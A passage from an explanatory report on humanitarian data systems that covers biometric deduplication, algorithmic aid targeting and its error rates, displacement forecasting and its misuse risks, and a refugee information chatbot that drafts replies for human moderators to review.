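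The tests also used random data instead of real scans, so they measured Janus's speed but not its accuracy. The secrecy also makes false matches harder to correct. In an ordinary register, staff can open the matching record and see that it belongs to a man of seventy, but Janus shows only that there is a match, so Mariam has no way to show that the other person is someone else. The system leaves the final decision to staff, and an agency that used it would need another way to check, such as asking community elders.

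An agency that already has a central register can at least make a stolen copy less useful. Stragapede and colleagues tested a method called PolyProtect, which mixes each template with secret numbers chosen for that person. It replaces seven values of the template, v1 to v7, with a single value:

p = c1 × v1^e1 + c2 × v2^e2 + … + c7 × v7^e7

The c's and e's are the person's secret numbers. If someone steals the register, the agency can choose new numbers and issue new templates, even though the person's face stays the same. The researchers then simulated an attack by a thief who has both the protected templates and the secret numbers. The result depended on how many values each group of seven shared with the next. The thief recovered almost none of the face templates when groups shared up to four values, but 98% when they shared six. Sharing more values also makes recognition more accurate,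 so an agency that simply picks the most accurate setting gets almost no protection against this attack.

Agencies can also look for duplicates without biometrics. Rausch and colleagues designed xDup to let organisations working in the same area find out whether they have registered the same people without showing each other their lists. Some organisations now exchange hashes of names and birth dates, but anyone with the hashes can check whether a particular person is on the list, and a small spelling difference hides a duplicate. In xDup, each organisation turns its records into strings of bits that are similar when the records are similar. A cryptographic procedure then reveals only which new records have a close match. A committee with a member from each organisation compares the full records and decides whether they are duplicates.

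On a register of about 100,000 people, the size a typical programme needs, xDup took three hours, which is acceptable for an overnight check. It missed 0.6% of duplicates, and its designers aimed to have it wrongly flag at most one new record in a thousand. They tested it on invented records with typical errors because they did not want to experiment on real refugees' data. Real records may be harder to check for duplicates, especially where many people share a few names and clerks enter 1 January for every unknown birthday.

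xDup works only if people give their real names, so an agency needs someone, such as village elders, to confirm them. Biometrics don't have this weakness. xDup also can't stop an organisation from asking about people it has never registered. If an armed group took over one field office, it could enter the names on its own list and learn which of them receive aid from the others. Rausch and colleagues point out that every deduplication system has this problem, and that an agency can only limit how many searches each office may make.

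## How often do algorithms exclude people who need aid?

An agency that can't afford to help everyone on its register has to choose whom to help, and it rarely knows what each family earns or spends. Many agencies use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's poverty from easily observed traits such as family size and housing. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use such tests in their social programmes, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Refugee operations use more varied methods. UNHCR's *Mapping of Targeting and Prioritization Approaches* (2023) lists a proxy means test in Egypt, a scorecard in Morocco and, jointly with WFP, fixed categories of people in Rwanda.

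### From a survey to a score

Since 2016 UNHCR and WFP have used a formula to distribute cash to Syrian refugees in Lebanon. In *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data*, Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues (2020) explain how they built and tested a version of this formula. Three of them worked for UNHCR.

They started with a 2018 survey of what 4,364 households spent, and matched each household to its file in UNHCR's database, which records age, gender, education, former occupation, disability and place of origin. A regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict an outcome, then produced a formula:

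log(spending per person) = p0 + p1 × x1 + p2 × x2 + … + pk × xk

The x's are the household's traits, the p's are their weights, and p0 is a constant. The researchers used the lasso, a type of regression that sets the weights of uninformative traits to zero, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. They then applied the weights to every family in the database, including those nobody had visited. Large families, families headed by women and families with few men of working age tended to get low scores. Anyone with predicted spending under 87 dollars per person per month, the Lebanese government's estimate of subsistence, counted as severely vulnerable.

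The cut-off can be a poverty line, as here, or the agency can rank all households and go down the list until the money runs out. In practice, the cut-off usually depends on the budget. In 2018 UNHCR and WFP paid monthly cash to about 56,000 severely vulnerable families, but the researchers' figures imply that about 110,000 were below the line. Many of the others received only food assistance.

Machine learning can replace the traits with existing data. A phone company records whom a customer calls, when, for how long and through which tower, and *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) also lists mobile data use and mobile money. A model learns which patterns are associated with poverty from a few thousand customers whose living standards were measured in a survey, then scores all the others. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains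 a similar method that uses satellite images to produce estimates for areas rather than families. The phone method avoids thousands of home visits, but it requires analysing a record of people's contacts and movements.

### What a 30% error does to 100,000 households

The exclusion error is the share of households in need that a selection method leaves out. The inclusion error is the share of selected households that are not in need. Suppose 100,000 households live in a district, 40,000 of them need aid, and an aid agency has money for 40,000. A formula with a 30% exclusion error reaches 28,000 needy households and leaves out 12,000. Since the agency still spends its whole budget, 12,000 households that don't need aid take their places, so the inclusion error is also 30%. A lottery for the same 40,000 places would leave out 24,000 needy households on average, twice as many as the formula.

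Readers should check which group an inclusion error is a share of. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, calculates it as a share of recipients but describes it as a share of non-poor households. In the example, the error would be 30% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

Moving the cut-off changes both errors. The table is based on the assumptions that the formula is more reliable for the poorest households and that about four in ten of the 10,000 households just above the original cut-off are in need.

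| Households selected | In need but left out | Exclusion error | Selected but not in need | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 23,500 | 59% | 3,500 | 18% |
| 40,000 | 12,000 | 30% | 12,000 | 30% |
| 50,000 | 8,000 | 20% | 18,000 | 36% |

With 20,000 places, even a perfect formula would leave out half of those in need, so most of the 59% exclusion rate is due to the limited budget. If a program selects 50,000 households but has money for full rations for only 40,000, it has to cut every ration by a fifth.

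The scoring model in *AllotNet* (2026) ranked households in a 2016 file from Kismayo, Somalia, where 641 households had a low food consumption score, a measure of how often they ate different kinds of food. With enough aid for only 15% of all households, the ranking missed 75% of the 641. With enough aid for 641 households, it missed 18%. In a 2019 file from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, where 60% of households had gaps in their data, it missed 49% of the households with low scores, even with enough aid for all of them.

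Appeals can correct some of the errors. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that when WFP cut its food aid in Lebanon in 2024, half of the households that no selection method would have kept appealed, as did 62% of those that three of the four methods would have kept. If the excluded households in the example appealed at these rates, the agency would get about 7,400 appeals from households in need and 24,000 from the rest. Suppose staff visit all of them, recognise 80% of the needy households and wrongly accept 10% of the others. The agency would then add about 5,900 needy households and 2,400 others, and the exclusion error would fall from 30% to about 15%. But it would need a fifth more money or have to cut rations by about 17%, and it would have to protect the notes from more than 31,000 home visits.

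In Lebanon, fewer than 1% of appeals had succeeded by June 2024, and about another 2% succeeded later. At that rate, fewer than 1,000 households in the example would get their aid back, and the exclusion error would stay above 27% even if all of those households were in need.

### How well the formulas work for refugees

Altındağ and colleagues put the exclusion error of their formula at 26.7% and the inclusion error at 30.9%. About 55% of refugees were below the line, so choosing that share of refugees at random would have missed about 45% of those in need. The formula was not much more accurate for the very poorest. In a programme that covers half of the refugees, the poorest tenth could get at most 20% of the aid, and the formula would have given them 15.3%. By that measure, it would have left out nearly a quarter of the poorest tenth.

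The usual alternative is to survey every family about its home and belongings. In a simulation, this lowered both error rates by only about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey would also have cost about 5 million dollars, enough to support 2,300 more families for a year. Adding one question about the type of housing to UNHCR's files would have achieved about the same improvement. This matters for data minimisation because an agency that tests each question this way can drop those that don't improve its decisions.

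In July 2018 the researchers checked the formula against 521 households not used to build it, and the errors were 29% to 30%, slightly lower than expected. This is good evidence that the formula had not merely fitted its original sample. But the check came only two or three months after the main survey, so it is weak evidence of how the formula performs after a year or two.

In Jordan, UNHCR worked with the World Bank on a proxy means test for refugees' cash assistance, and in 2021 it extended the underlying assessment to Syrians in camps and refugees of other nationalities, according to its *Vulnerability Assessment Framework (VAF)*. *Optimal targeting under budget constraints in a humanitarian context* (Verme and Gigliarano, 2019) uses WFP's 2014 food vouchers for Syrians in Jordan to show how to choose a cut-off. It compares the share of poor households that get aid with the share of other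 households that also get it at every possible cut-off, then picks the best one for a given budget, coverage or poverty line. This makes the trade-off visible, but it doesn't determine how to weigh leaving out hungry families against wasting rations.

Jordan also had a sensible safeguard against the formula's mistakes. Humanitarian agencies there agreed on "re-inclusion criteria", and a refugee who met one of them would keep assistance whatever the model predicted (UNHCR, 2015).

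### Four methods, four lists

In January 2024, WFP had to cut a food aid programme in Lebanon, which served Lebanese families rather than refugees, from 58,501 households to 25,160, or 43% of the original number. This gave Baliki and colleagues, from WFP and the research centre ISDC, a rare chance to compare selection methods in a randomised trial. They divided the households at random into four groups and applied a different method to each. Three methods were proxy means tests, which predicted spending, food consumption, or a combined measure of food security. The fourth was a points system based on what 28 aid experts considered signs of need, such as having no income.

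Only 13% of the households would have kept their food under all four methods, and 26% under none. For the other 61%, the result depended on which method WFP applied. Women headed 53% of the households that the experts' points system selected, compared with 25% to 32% under the proxy means tests. Whether an exclusion is an error depends on how need is defined, and here four reasonable definitions produced very different lists.

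After about six and twelve months, Baliki and colleagues found no consistent differences between the four groups in average food consumption, finances or mental health. They still considered the experts' system the weakest. Of the households it excluded, 56% appealed, compared with 50% under the test that predicted spending. It also did worse on wealth, as 38% of the households it excluded had below-average wealth, compared with 30% under the proxy means tests. The wealth comparison is partly circular, because proxy means tests use belongings to predict need and the researchers also measured wealth by belongings. The appeals are better evidence, because families did not know which method had excluded them.

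The trial also found that six months after losing their parcels, families ate less well, borrowed more, were less satisfied with their lives and trusted aid agencies much less. Households that several methods rated as vulnerable suffered most. WFP gave 960 families six months' notice, but once their aid ended they did no better than the others, probably because they had nothing to save. Baliki and colleagues suggest giving priority to households that several methods identify as vulnerable. This costs little if one survey supplies the data for all the methods, as it did in Lebanon.

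### Phone records in Togo and Afghanistan

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send Covid-19 relief to poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household poverty and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, evaluated the method they had helped the government develop. Wealth estimates based on satellite images were used to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The team then surveyed 8,915 phone users, trained a model on their phone records, and used it to estimate other users' living standards. There was money for 29% of people in these areas.

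The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have left out. The figures in the nationwide column come from a simulation using an earlier household survey.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated nationwide programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger areas | 61% | 55% |
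| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Index of belongings | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test with a full, current register | Not measured | 37% |

Aiken and colleagues report that the phone method made 4% to 21% fewer exclusion errors than area-wide selection, but 9% to 35% more than methods that need a full register. These are relative figures. The fall from 67% to 53%, for example, is a 21% reduction. The phone method was the best available option, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach.

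The rural figure of 53% partly reflects disagreement between two estimates of poverty. A phone interview was too short to measure spending, so the team judged the model against a proxy means test, which explains about 48% of the variation in spending. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the accuracy of models for Togo differed between regions, so people in some places were more likely to be misclassified than the average suggests.

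Most eligible people were excluded before the model could misclassify them. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40% of eligible people tried to register, that 72% of those who tried succeeded, and that the model recognised 47% of the poor. If these steps were fully independent, which they are not, the programme would have reached about one in seven of the people it was meant for. They found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but this comparison covered only households with phone records. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men.

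The Togo programme's method came from a study in Afghanistan. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 535 phone-owning households in poor villages of Balkh province, where a government programme had already identified the "ultra-poor" through village rankings and home visits. The phone model missed 58% of the ultra-poor households, an index of belongings missed 51% and a measure of spending missed 55%, whereas a lottery would have missed 73%. The three methods mostly misclassified different families, so combining them worked better than using any one alone.

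The researchers then added households without phones. If these households were ranked first for aid, the phone method remained about as good as the others. If they were ranked last, as they would be in a programme that relied only on phone records, it was barely better than a lottery. This result matters most to aid agencies, because the poorest households were the least likely to own a phone. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, also warns that digital selection can miss the most marginalised people.

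Low cost is a strong argument for using phone data. The Afghan study estimated that screening a household costs $4 with a proxy means test, $2.20 through community selection and almost nothing with phone records. A proxy means test for the roughly 126,000 households that the programme screened would have cost about half a million dollars, or 4% of the programme's budget. An agency that asks each person for consent face to face would lose most of the saving.

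### The dispute over Takaful in Jordan

Takaful is a cash programme for Jordanian citizens, with financing from the World Bank. It first removes families that don't meet basic conditions and then ranks the rest with an algorithm. Toh and Braunschweiger (2023) report in *Jordan* that the algorithm uses 57 indicators, including household size and ownership of cars, livestock and businesses. Human Rights Watch interviewed applicants, recipients, officials and activists, and concluded that the algorithm deprives people of their right to social security. AP (2023) reported that it excludes some owners of modest businesses who are in need. A family may need its car or stall to earn any income, so a formula that treats these as wealth misjudges that family's need.

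According to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank acknowledges that poverty targeting has problems but believes better technology will make it more accurate. In an interview on a World Bank blog, Verme, a World Bank economist, accepts that humanitarian aid should in principle be for everyone, but argues for targeting because budgets can't keep up with need. He was discussing humanitarian aid in general, not answering the criticism of Takaful.

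Human Rights Watch's interviews can't provide an error rate, but they do show that particular families were wrongly excluded. This evidence and the Bank's position are more compatible than their dispute suggests, because a formula can reach more poor families than a lottery and still exclude the same kinds of family every year. A general improvement in accuracy may not help those families, but a rule like Jordan's re-inclusion criteria for refugees would.

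### Choosing without a formula

Many aid agencies let communities choose who receives aid. Villagers know things that no database contains, but they may also favour relatives or leave out newcomers, which is a particular risk for displaced people. Altındağ and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia in which communities misclassified about 33% of households and a proxy means test about 30%, but people were more satisfied with the programme when communities chose. However, Aiken and colleagues cite evidence in their Afghan study that people may consider community selection less legitimate. An older review of eight proxy means tests and fourteen community-based programmes also found little difference in accuracy between the two methods. In a quarter of all the programmes it reviewed, including those that used other selection methods, the poor received less than they would have if the aid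 had been handed out at random.

Giving aid to everyone in an area excludes only people who live elsewhere or are not on the list. The Togo figures of 52% to 67% are high because poor people also live outside the chosen areas. In the example with 100,000 households, universal aid would bring the exclusion error to zero and the inclusion error to 60%, and each household would get 40% of a ration. Aiken and colleagues calculated that in Togo every selection method would have done more good than dividing $4 million equally among 154,238 people, or about $26 each. Their result assumes that extra money matters more to poorer people and that the agency chooses the number of recipients well. The case for universal aid is stronger in a new camp, where almost everyone needs aid and a survey would take months. Universal aid also requires much less personal data than any alternative.

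Self-targeting relies on people to come forward, for instance by queuing, working for the aid or filling in an application. Another experiment in Indonesia found that it could improve accuracy, because better-off people didn't bother to apply. But in Togo only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, so roughly 70% of eligible people never reached the algorithm. Many of them may not have heard of the programme or may have struggled with the phone menu. Successful registrations took four attempts on average.

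### When a fraud alert stops the payment

A household selected for aid can still lose it later if a fraud model flags the household. Suppose 1% of the 40,000 recipient households are cheating. A model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest households would flag 320 cheating households and 792 honest ones, so about seven in ten flagged households would be honest. If the model ran every month and its false flags fell at random, about one honest household in five would be flagged within a year. In practice, the false flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same households, such as families that share a phone.

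An agency can set the model to raise fewer alarms. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the model still caught half of the cheats, 200 of about 240 flags would be correct. The agency would miss 200 cheats and lose one ration to each. A wrongly flagged household also loses one ration, but it may have nothing else to eat.

What an aid agency does after a fraud model flags a family matters even more than the model's error rate. If the agency sends someone to visit, a false alarm takes up an hour of that person's time. If it suspends payment until someone has checked, the family can go hungry while it waits. Fraud models in humanitarian aid seem to have no published false alarm rates, so the best warning comes from unemployment benefits in the US state of Michigan. Between 2013 and 2015, the state let a computer system accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these accusations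 and found no fraud in about 93% of them.

### Why the errors go unseen

A survey of aid recipients can give an idea of the inclusion error, because households that get too much aid stay in the programme. It can't measure the exclusion error, because households that get nothing aren't surveyed. For instance, WFP's routine monitoring in Lebanon surveyed 1,000 households that were receiving food parcels in July 2023. It showed that 44% consumed less than they needed to meet basic needs, which helped WFP decide how many households to keep in the programme.

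Even careful validation misses unregistered people if it starts from the register. Altındağ and colleagues drew both their main sample and their 521 test households from UNHCR's database, so their 26.7% figure leaves out refugees whom UNHCR had never recorded. Leaving them out can make a large difference in a country like Chad, where one refugee in four was not individually registered. If a formula there missed 30% of the registered families in need, and unregistered families were equally poor and got nothing, about 48% of all families in need would be excluded.

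Training data can leave out the most dangerous places. Lebanon's 2023 household survey, which WFP used to train its three formulas, included no face-to-face interviews in Baalbek-Hermel, Nabatieh and South Lebanon because of security problems, but WFP applied the formulas there anyway. About 7,200 of the 25,160 households that kept their food parcels lived in these three governorates, and nobody can tell how well the formulas worked for those households or for the neighbours the formulas excluded.

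Formulas also go out of date, especially when people have to move. Even in Togo, which had no mass displacement, using a model or phone records about 18 months old reduced the share of correctly chosen recipients by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the phone method had gained over choosing whole areas. Families that flee often lose the things such models rely on, including their animals, their car and the phone number they have used for years. Their type of housing, the most useful extra question in the study of Syrian refugees, can also change suddenly.

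In its Lebanon trial, WFP used formulas based on survey data from early 2023 and household records from August and September of that year. A year later, war with Israel displaced more than a quarter of the people in the country. WFP did not rerun its formulas, but sent emergency cash to households in the areas with the most fighting or the most displaced people. Of the families it had cut from food aid in January, 74% received three months of that cash.

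## Can forecasts of displacement harm the people they describe?

Aid agencies want to forecast where people will flee so that food and shelter are ready when they arrive. Most data protection rules don't cover these forecasts because they contain no names. But a forecast could still endanger a village if someone who wants to stop or attack its inhabitants can read it.

### From registration records to a forecast

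UNHCR's *Modelling Gridded Forced Displacement Across Africa* (2026) divides 25 countries, including Sudan and Chad, into 6,221 cells about 55 km across. It uses UNHCR's registration database to count how many refugees fled each cell in each month since January 2010. Mariam's answers about where she came from would add her household to one of these counts.

They then described each cell with 180 variables, such as conflict events and deaths, rainfall, drought, food security and travel time to markets. The variables also include where ethnic groups and Somali clans live. The models learn from past months which conditions tend to come before an outflow, then estimate, one, three or six months ahead, whether 0 to 10, 11 to 500 or more than 500 people will leave a cell.

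Nobody fled in 90.5% of the monthly counts, so a model that always predicted "nobody" would usually be right but would be useless. Forecasters therefore compare a model with a simple baseline, here the assumption that the last observation will repeat. For outflows of more than 500 people, which made up less than 0.3% of cases, UNHCR used a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of large outflows that the alarms catch) across all alarm thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing would score below 0.003. The best model scored 0.61 three months ahead and 0.49 six months ahead, compared with 0.36 and 0.22 for the baseline.

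This score favours the model because it depends on how well probabilities are ranked, and the baseline only gives a category. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), measures how well the predicted categories match what happened. Overall, the model's F1 was 0.757 three months ahead and 0.667 six months ahead, and the baseline's was 0.756 and 0.653. The model is much better than the baseline for ranking places to watch, but barely better for predicting their category. UNHCR acknowledges that its models predict large, sudden displacement poorly.

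### Which systems are running, and what they have triggered

UNHCR began forecasting displacement with Project Jetson, which its Innovation Service launched in 2017. Jetson predicted monthly arrivals in 18 regions of Somalia from data on conflict, wages, commodity prices, climate and earlier movements. UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab, helped test its models. UNHCR does not vouch for the accuracy of the predictions, according to the project's code page. Jetson was an experiment, and there seems to be no public sign that it still produces forecasts in 2026 or ever triggered a particular aid decision. UNHCR has since moved on to other models, including the gridded one and a country-level warning system that Henningsen (2025) describes in *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement*.

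The Danish Refugee Council, an NGO, developed Foresight with IBM. The model uses 148 indicators from open sources to predict the total number of people displaced from a country one to three years ahead. Its error is the difference between the forecast and the actual number, as a percentage of the actual number, so a forecast of 1.1 million is 10% off if the true figure is 1 million. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020) compares Foresight with the assumption that nothing changes, in tests covering 2010 to 2015.

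| Average error | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Foresight | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan, no change | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Myanmar, Foresight | 8.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Myanmar, no change | 15.1% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

Foresight's advantage for Afghanistan was larger in a longer test, up to 2019, where its one-year error was 8% and the baseline's was 11.2%. Aid planners' figures are another obvious comparison, since planners have to write down an expected number anyway. In *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, Kjærum and Madsen (2025), who both work for the Danish Refugee Council, calculated that the planning figures in 123 humanitarian response plans were off by 23% on average, while Foresight's forecasts for the same cases were off by 19%.

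Foresight performs poorly when a warning would be most useful. According to the Danish Refugee Council's *Future Displacement Forecasts* (2023), it failed to predict the mass flight from Ukraine in 2022 because it only used data up to the previous year. About 60% of its forecasts are too low, but it can also overestimate. In March 2025 it predicted 4.2 million more displaced people that year, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Forcibly displaced to surge by 6.7 mln in 2025-2026*. The global total fell from 123.2 million to 117.8 million, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *117.8 million people displaced* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable because Foresight covers only some countries, but the predicted direction was wrong. Foresight is still running, and the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) contains its predictions for 2026 and 2027.

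National displacement totals can help set budgets, but they don't show where to deliver aid. The Danish Refugee Council therefore built a second model, AHEAD, which forecasts displacement in provinces and districts three to four months ahead. In 315 tests on past data from Burkina Faso, its average error was 15%, compared with 21% for assuming no change. Where displacement had risen by more than about a third, the error was 34%. Kjærum and Madsen also tested a rule that triggers aid when AHEAD predicts at least 1,200 more displaced people. The rule was right 69% of the time, missed a real increase in 17% of cases and raised a false alarm in 14%. With a threshold of 10,000 people, the rule was right 90% of the time but would trigger aid in only 12% of cases. If real increases of that size were equally rare, an agency that never acted would be right 88% of the time.

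In a review of conflict forecasting for OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, Caldwell (2022) found too little justification for letting conflict models trigger aid on their own. The models were poor at predicting new conflicts and relied mostly on the fact that existing ones tend to continue. The link between a predicted conflict and the help people would need was also unclear. The Centre keeps a catalogue of predictive models and has published a *Model Report* on CAST, the conflict alert system of the monitoring group ACLED.

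The Danish Refugee Council therefore uses a second trigger, based on warning signs that local people recognise. In Akobo, South Sudan, peace committees named cattle raids on the edge of town, families moving in from the outskirts and young men disappearing from the markets. The accuracy of such signs is hard to measure. In the Sahel, a rule based on how freely people felt able to move was 81% accurate in predicting whether the next month's violence would be in the highest quarter. Always predicting that it would not be would be about 75% accurate.

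AHEAD has triggered at least two responses. In mid-May 2024 it forecast that 1,500 people around Akobo would flee within three months, above the threshold of 1,000, and the Danish Refugee Council paid for talks between the communities. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* credits the talks with reducing violence and saving up to 6.60 euros for every euro spent. One case can't establish that, because if few people fled, the talks may have worked or the forecast may have been a false alarm. The same year, in Dédougou, Burkina Faso, the Danish Refugee Council and local alert committees prepared residents for new arrivals, as Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo describe. WFP, which has tested AHEAD in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan, says that a pilot in Burkina Faso cut the average response time from 80 to 40 days. The faster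 response is a more convincing benefit, since an agency can measure it directly.

The AHEAD programme is due to run in seven countries until December 2027, but acting on conflict forecasts is still rare. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* counts 262 plans for acting ahead of a crisis that were active in 2025, and only a small fraction of them dealt with conflict.

### Harm to a group nobody has named

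Suppose a forecast shows that more than 500 people will probably leave one grid cell in Darfur within three months. The forecast identifies nobody, but anyone can use public maps to look up which ethnic group lives there and which border crossing is closest. They can then work out which group will probably be on the move, and roughly when and where.

The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Signal Code*, a set of rights concerning information in crises, calls such material demographically identifiable information, meaning data points that can be used to identify, classify and track individuals or groups by traits such as ethnicity, religion, occupation or location. UNICEF (2020) includes it under the broader term "group data" and notes that members of a group may not know the group exists. The inhabitants of a grid cell are such a group, and they neither chose to belong to it nor have anyone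 to represent them.

Data protection law mostly misses this harm, though the UN Secretariat's policy on data that could endanger people is an exception. Mariam can ask UNHCR to correct her record, but the forecast contains no record of her. Her consent wouldn't solve the problem either, since the neighbours who stayed behind would bear much of the risk. Raymond (2017) made this case early on in *Beyond "Do No Harm" and Individual Consent*.

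Group data can also become personal data. If four people fled a cell in one month, they may well be one family, and an exact count could point to them. UNHCR's categories hide such small counts because the lowest covers 0 to 10 people, although UNHCR chose the categories for statistical and operational reasons.

### Who else could use a forecast?

A forecast that helps an agency position food along a road can also help an army block that road. Kjærum and Madsen warn that one side in a conflict could read a prediction of violence and strike first. Sharing forecasts with local authorities is normally sensible, but not where those authorities are fighting. The National's opinion piece *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) also warns that a neighbouring country could close its border early in response to a forecast.

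Some of these dangers are more realistic than others. A militia that plans to attack a village doesn't need a forecast to know that its people will flee, and a forecast for 3,000 square kilometres over three months is too coarse to help anyone find a family on a path. Phone locations combined with satellite images are more dangerous. Gilbert (2025) warns in *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian Operations* that they let hostile actors follow large groups of people as they move. A border agency could use a displacement forecast, because a few months' notice gives it the time it needs to move guards or build a fence.

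The documented cases come from Europe and concern border agencies. TNI (2026), a research institute critical of EU border policy, describes CLANDESTINO, an EU project that estimated how many irregular migrants lived in 12 countries. Its partners included a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants. Frontex, the EU's border agency, used the project's database in its annual risk analysis between 2010 and 2014. The project's researchers had concluded in 2009 that falling numbers made hasty emergency measures and bigger border budgets unnecessary. CLANDESTINO produced estimates, not forecasts, and nobody has shown that they harmed a particular person, but the case shows that a border agency will use research data about migrants if it can get them.

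The dispute over forecasting itself was about ITFLOWS, a project that received about 5 million euros from the EU. It built the EUMigraTool, which predicts arrivals and possible tensions with residents. One of its models mostly used Google Trends data on what potential migrants search for online. In 2022 Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* revealed draft reports in which the project's own ethics board warned that governments could use the data to "create ghettos of migrants". Frontex had supplied data and praised the project's potential. Kjærum, who sat on the ITFLOWS users' board, feared that some governments would respond to the information with "more barbed wire". In an open letter published in Statewatch's *Using AI tools to predict migration flows*, civil society groups demanded an immediate halt, because authorities could use the tool to stop people at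 the border.

The project's coordinator responded that the tool was for NGOs, not governments. TNI reports that project members privately admitted to researchers that they felt pressure to let EU agencies use it because they depended on EU money. According to CORDIS's *Predictive tool to help NGOs better manage migrant needs*, 20 NGOs tried out the tool, which remained a prototype in need of more funding. There is no public evidence that a border agency used it, that a government closed a border because of a humanitarian forecast, or that an armed group used one to plan an attack. Such uses would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. Frontex has also been developing its own early-warning mechanism, so it would still have had forecasts if the EUMigraTool had been stopped.

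Forecasts can also do harm even if no hostile group reads them. If a forecast of violence is wrong, families may sell their animals, leave, and lose everything needlessly. But failing to forecast a crisis can do harm too. Three weeks before hundreds of thousands of Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in August 2017, UNHCR rated the risk of an emergency there as medium. It had a small team and few supplies, and had to import more supplies after people arrived. Gilbert argues that where aid workers cannot get in, a prediction nobody can fully explain may be better than waiting, because people could die during the delay.

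### What the safeguards cost

Releasing only coarse forecasts is probably the most effective protection, but it makes them much less useful. The 2020 model card explains that Foresight left out where in a country people would flee and where they would go, partly for ethical reasons, and that this "limits the operational relevance of the model". National figures also made Foresight less accurate where fighting was local, as in Myanmar. In the same year, the Danish Refugee Council started work on AHEAD, which provides much of the missing local detail.

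Delay makes a forecast even less useful, because a forecast only helps in advance. If an agency published a three-month forecast two months late, aid workers would have about 30 days left to respond, fewer than the 40 that the faster response in Burkina Faso took. None of the systems described here is known to deliberately delay its forecasts. Delay makes more sense for counts of past displacement, which researchers need but truck drivers don't.

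Restricting access to forecasts allows them to stay detailed for those who need them. The EUMigraTool is open only to registered NGOs and municipalities. But municipalities are part of the state, and registered users can pass on what they learn. Restrictions also exclude small local groups that could use the forecasts and outside researchers who could check them.

Peer review can stop a bad model, but it can't control who reads a good model's forecasts. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's process has five steps: a model card, a technical review, a plan for using the model, an ethical review and a final report. It takes experts' time, and developers choose whether to submit a model. Foresight's model card lists misallocated resources as the main risk of wrong predictions. It doesn't cover what a hostile reader could do with a correct prediction, which is left to the ethical review.

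The Danish Refugee Council also releases information in stages. In Akobo, a forecast alone leads only to preparations, such as mobilising staff and assessing needs. The council warns communities once local signals support the forecast, which avoids needless panic but gives families less time to prepare. Kjærum and Madsen count assessing needs as a low-risk early step, but it includes identifying vulnerable households before they flee, so staff draw up a list of names in the place where they expect an attack. An agency that does this should keep the list somewhere else, or wait and register people where they arrive.

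## Are chatbots and triage tools safe for people in crisis?

People who have just arrived in a new place need to know which office is open, whether a document is still valid and where a sick child can see a doctor. Agencies have too few staff to answer everyone, so some now use AI to draft replies or decide which messages staff read first. The best-documented example is Signpost, an information service that the NGOs International Rescue Committee (IRC) and Mercy Corps launched in 2015. It has used language models since 2024, according to Alternatives Humanitaires.

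### The path of one message

In an invented example, Mariam's brother Idris has reached Athens. He writes to Signpost on WhatsApp, in Arabic, to ask how to postpone his asylum interview. In his last sentence he mentions that a man in his hostel has threatened him with a knife.

Idris's message arrives in Zendesk, a customer-service program, which creates a ticket with his phone number, the time and the text. If he had commented on Signpost's Facebook page instead, anyone could have read the comment. People sometimes do this by mistake, and according to Signpost's *Private vs Public Communication*, moderators then delete the comment and continue by private message.

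To answer the question about the interview, the AI uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software turns his question and every article in Signpost's library into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It picks the closest articles and gives them to a language model, which drafts a reply from them. According to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024), local organisations vet the information. Using these articles makes invented answers less likely, but the system can't retrieve information missing from the library, and it will repeat outdated information.

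A moderator then checks the draft, corrects it and sends it. Moderators may send only vetted information and may not give legal advice on an individual case. Signpost's *Your Role as a Digital Community Liaison* also requires them to pass cases of violence or suspected child abuse to a supervisor or specialist immediately, which depends on someone noticing the signs of danger.

### Who can read the message

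| Step | Data it creates | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Idris writes | Phone number or Facebook profile, time, text or voice | Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Facebook |
| The ticket opens | Conversation history, language, subject labels | Zendesk |
| The AI drafts a reply | A copy of the question, the articles found, the draft | The company that runs the model |
| A moderator reviews it | The corrected reply, quality scores | Signpost's evaluators |
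| A specialist takes over | Contact details and an account of the danger | Other organisations that can help |

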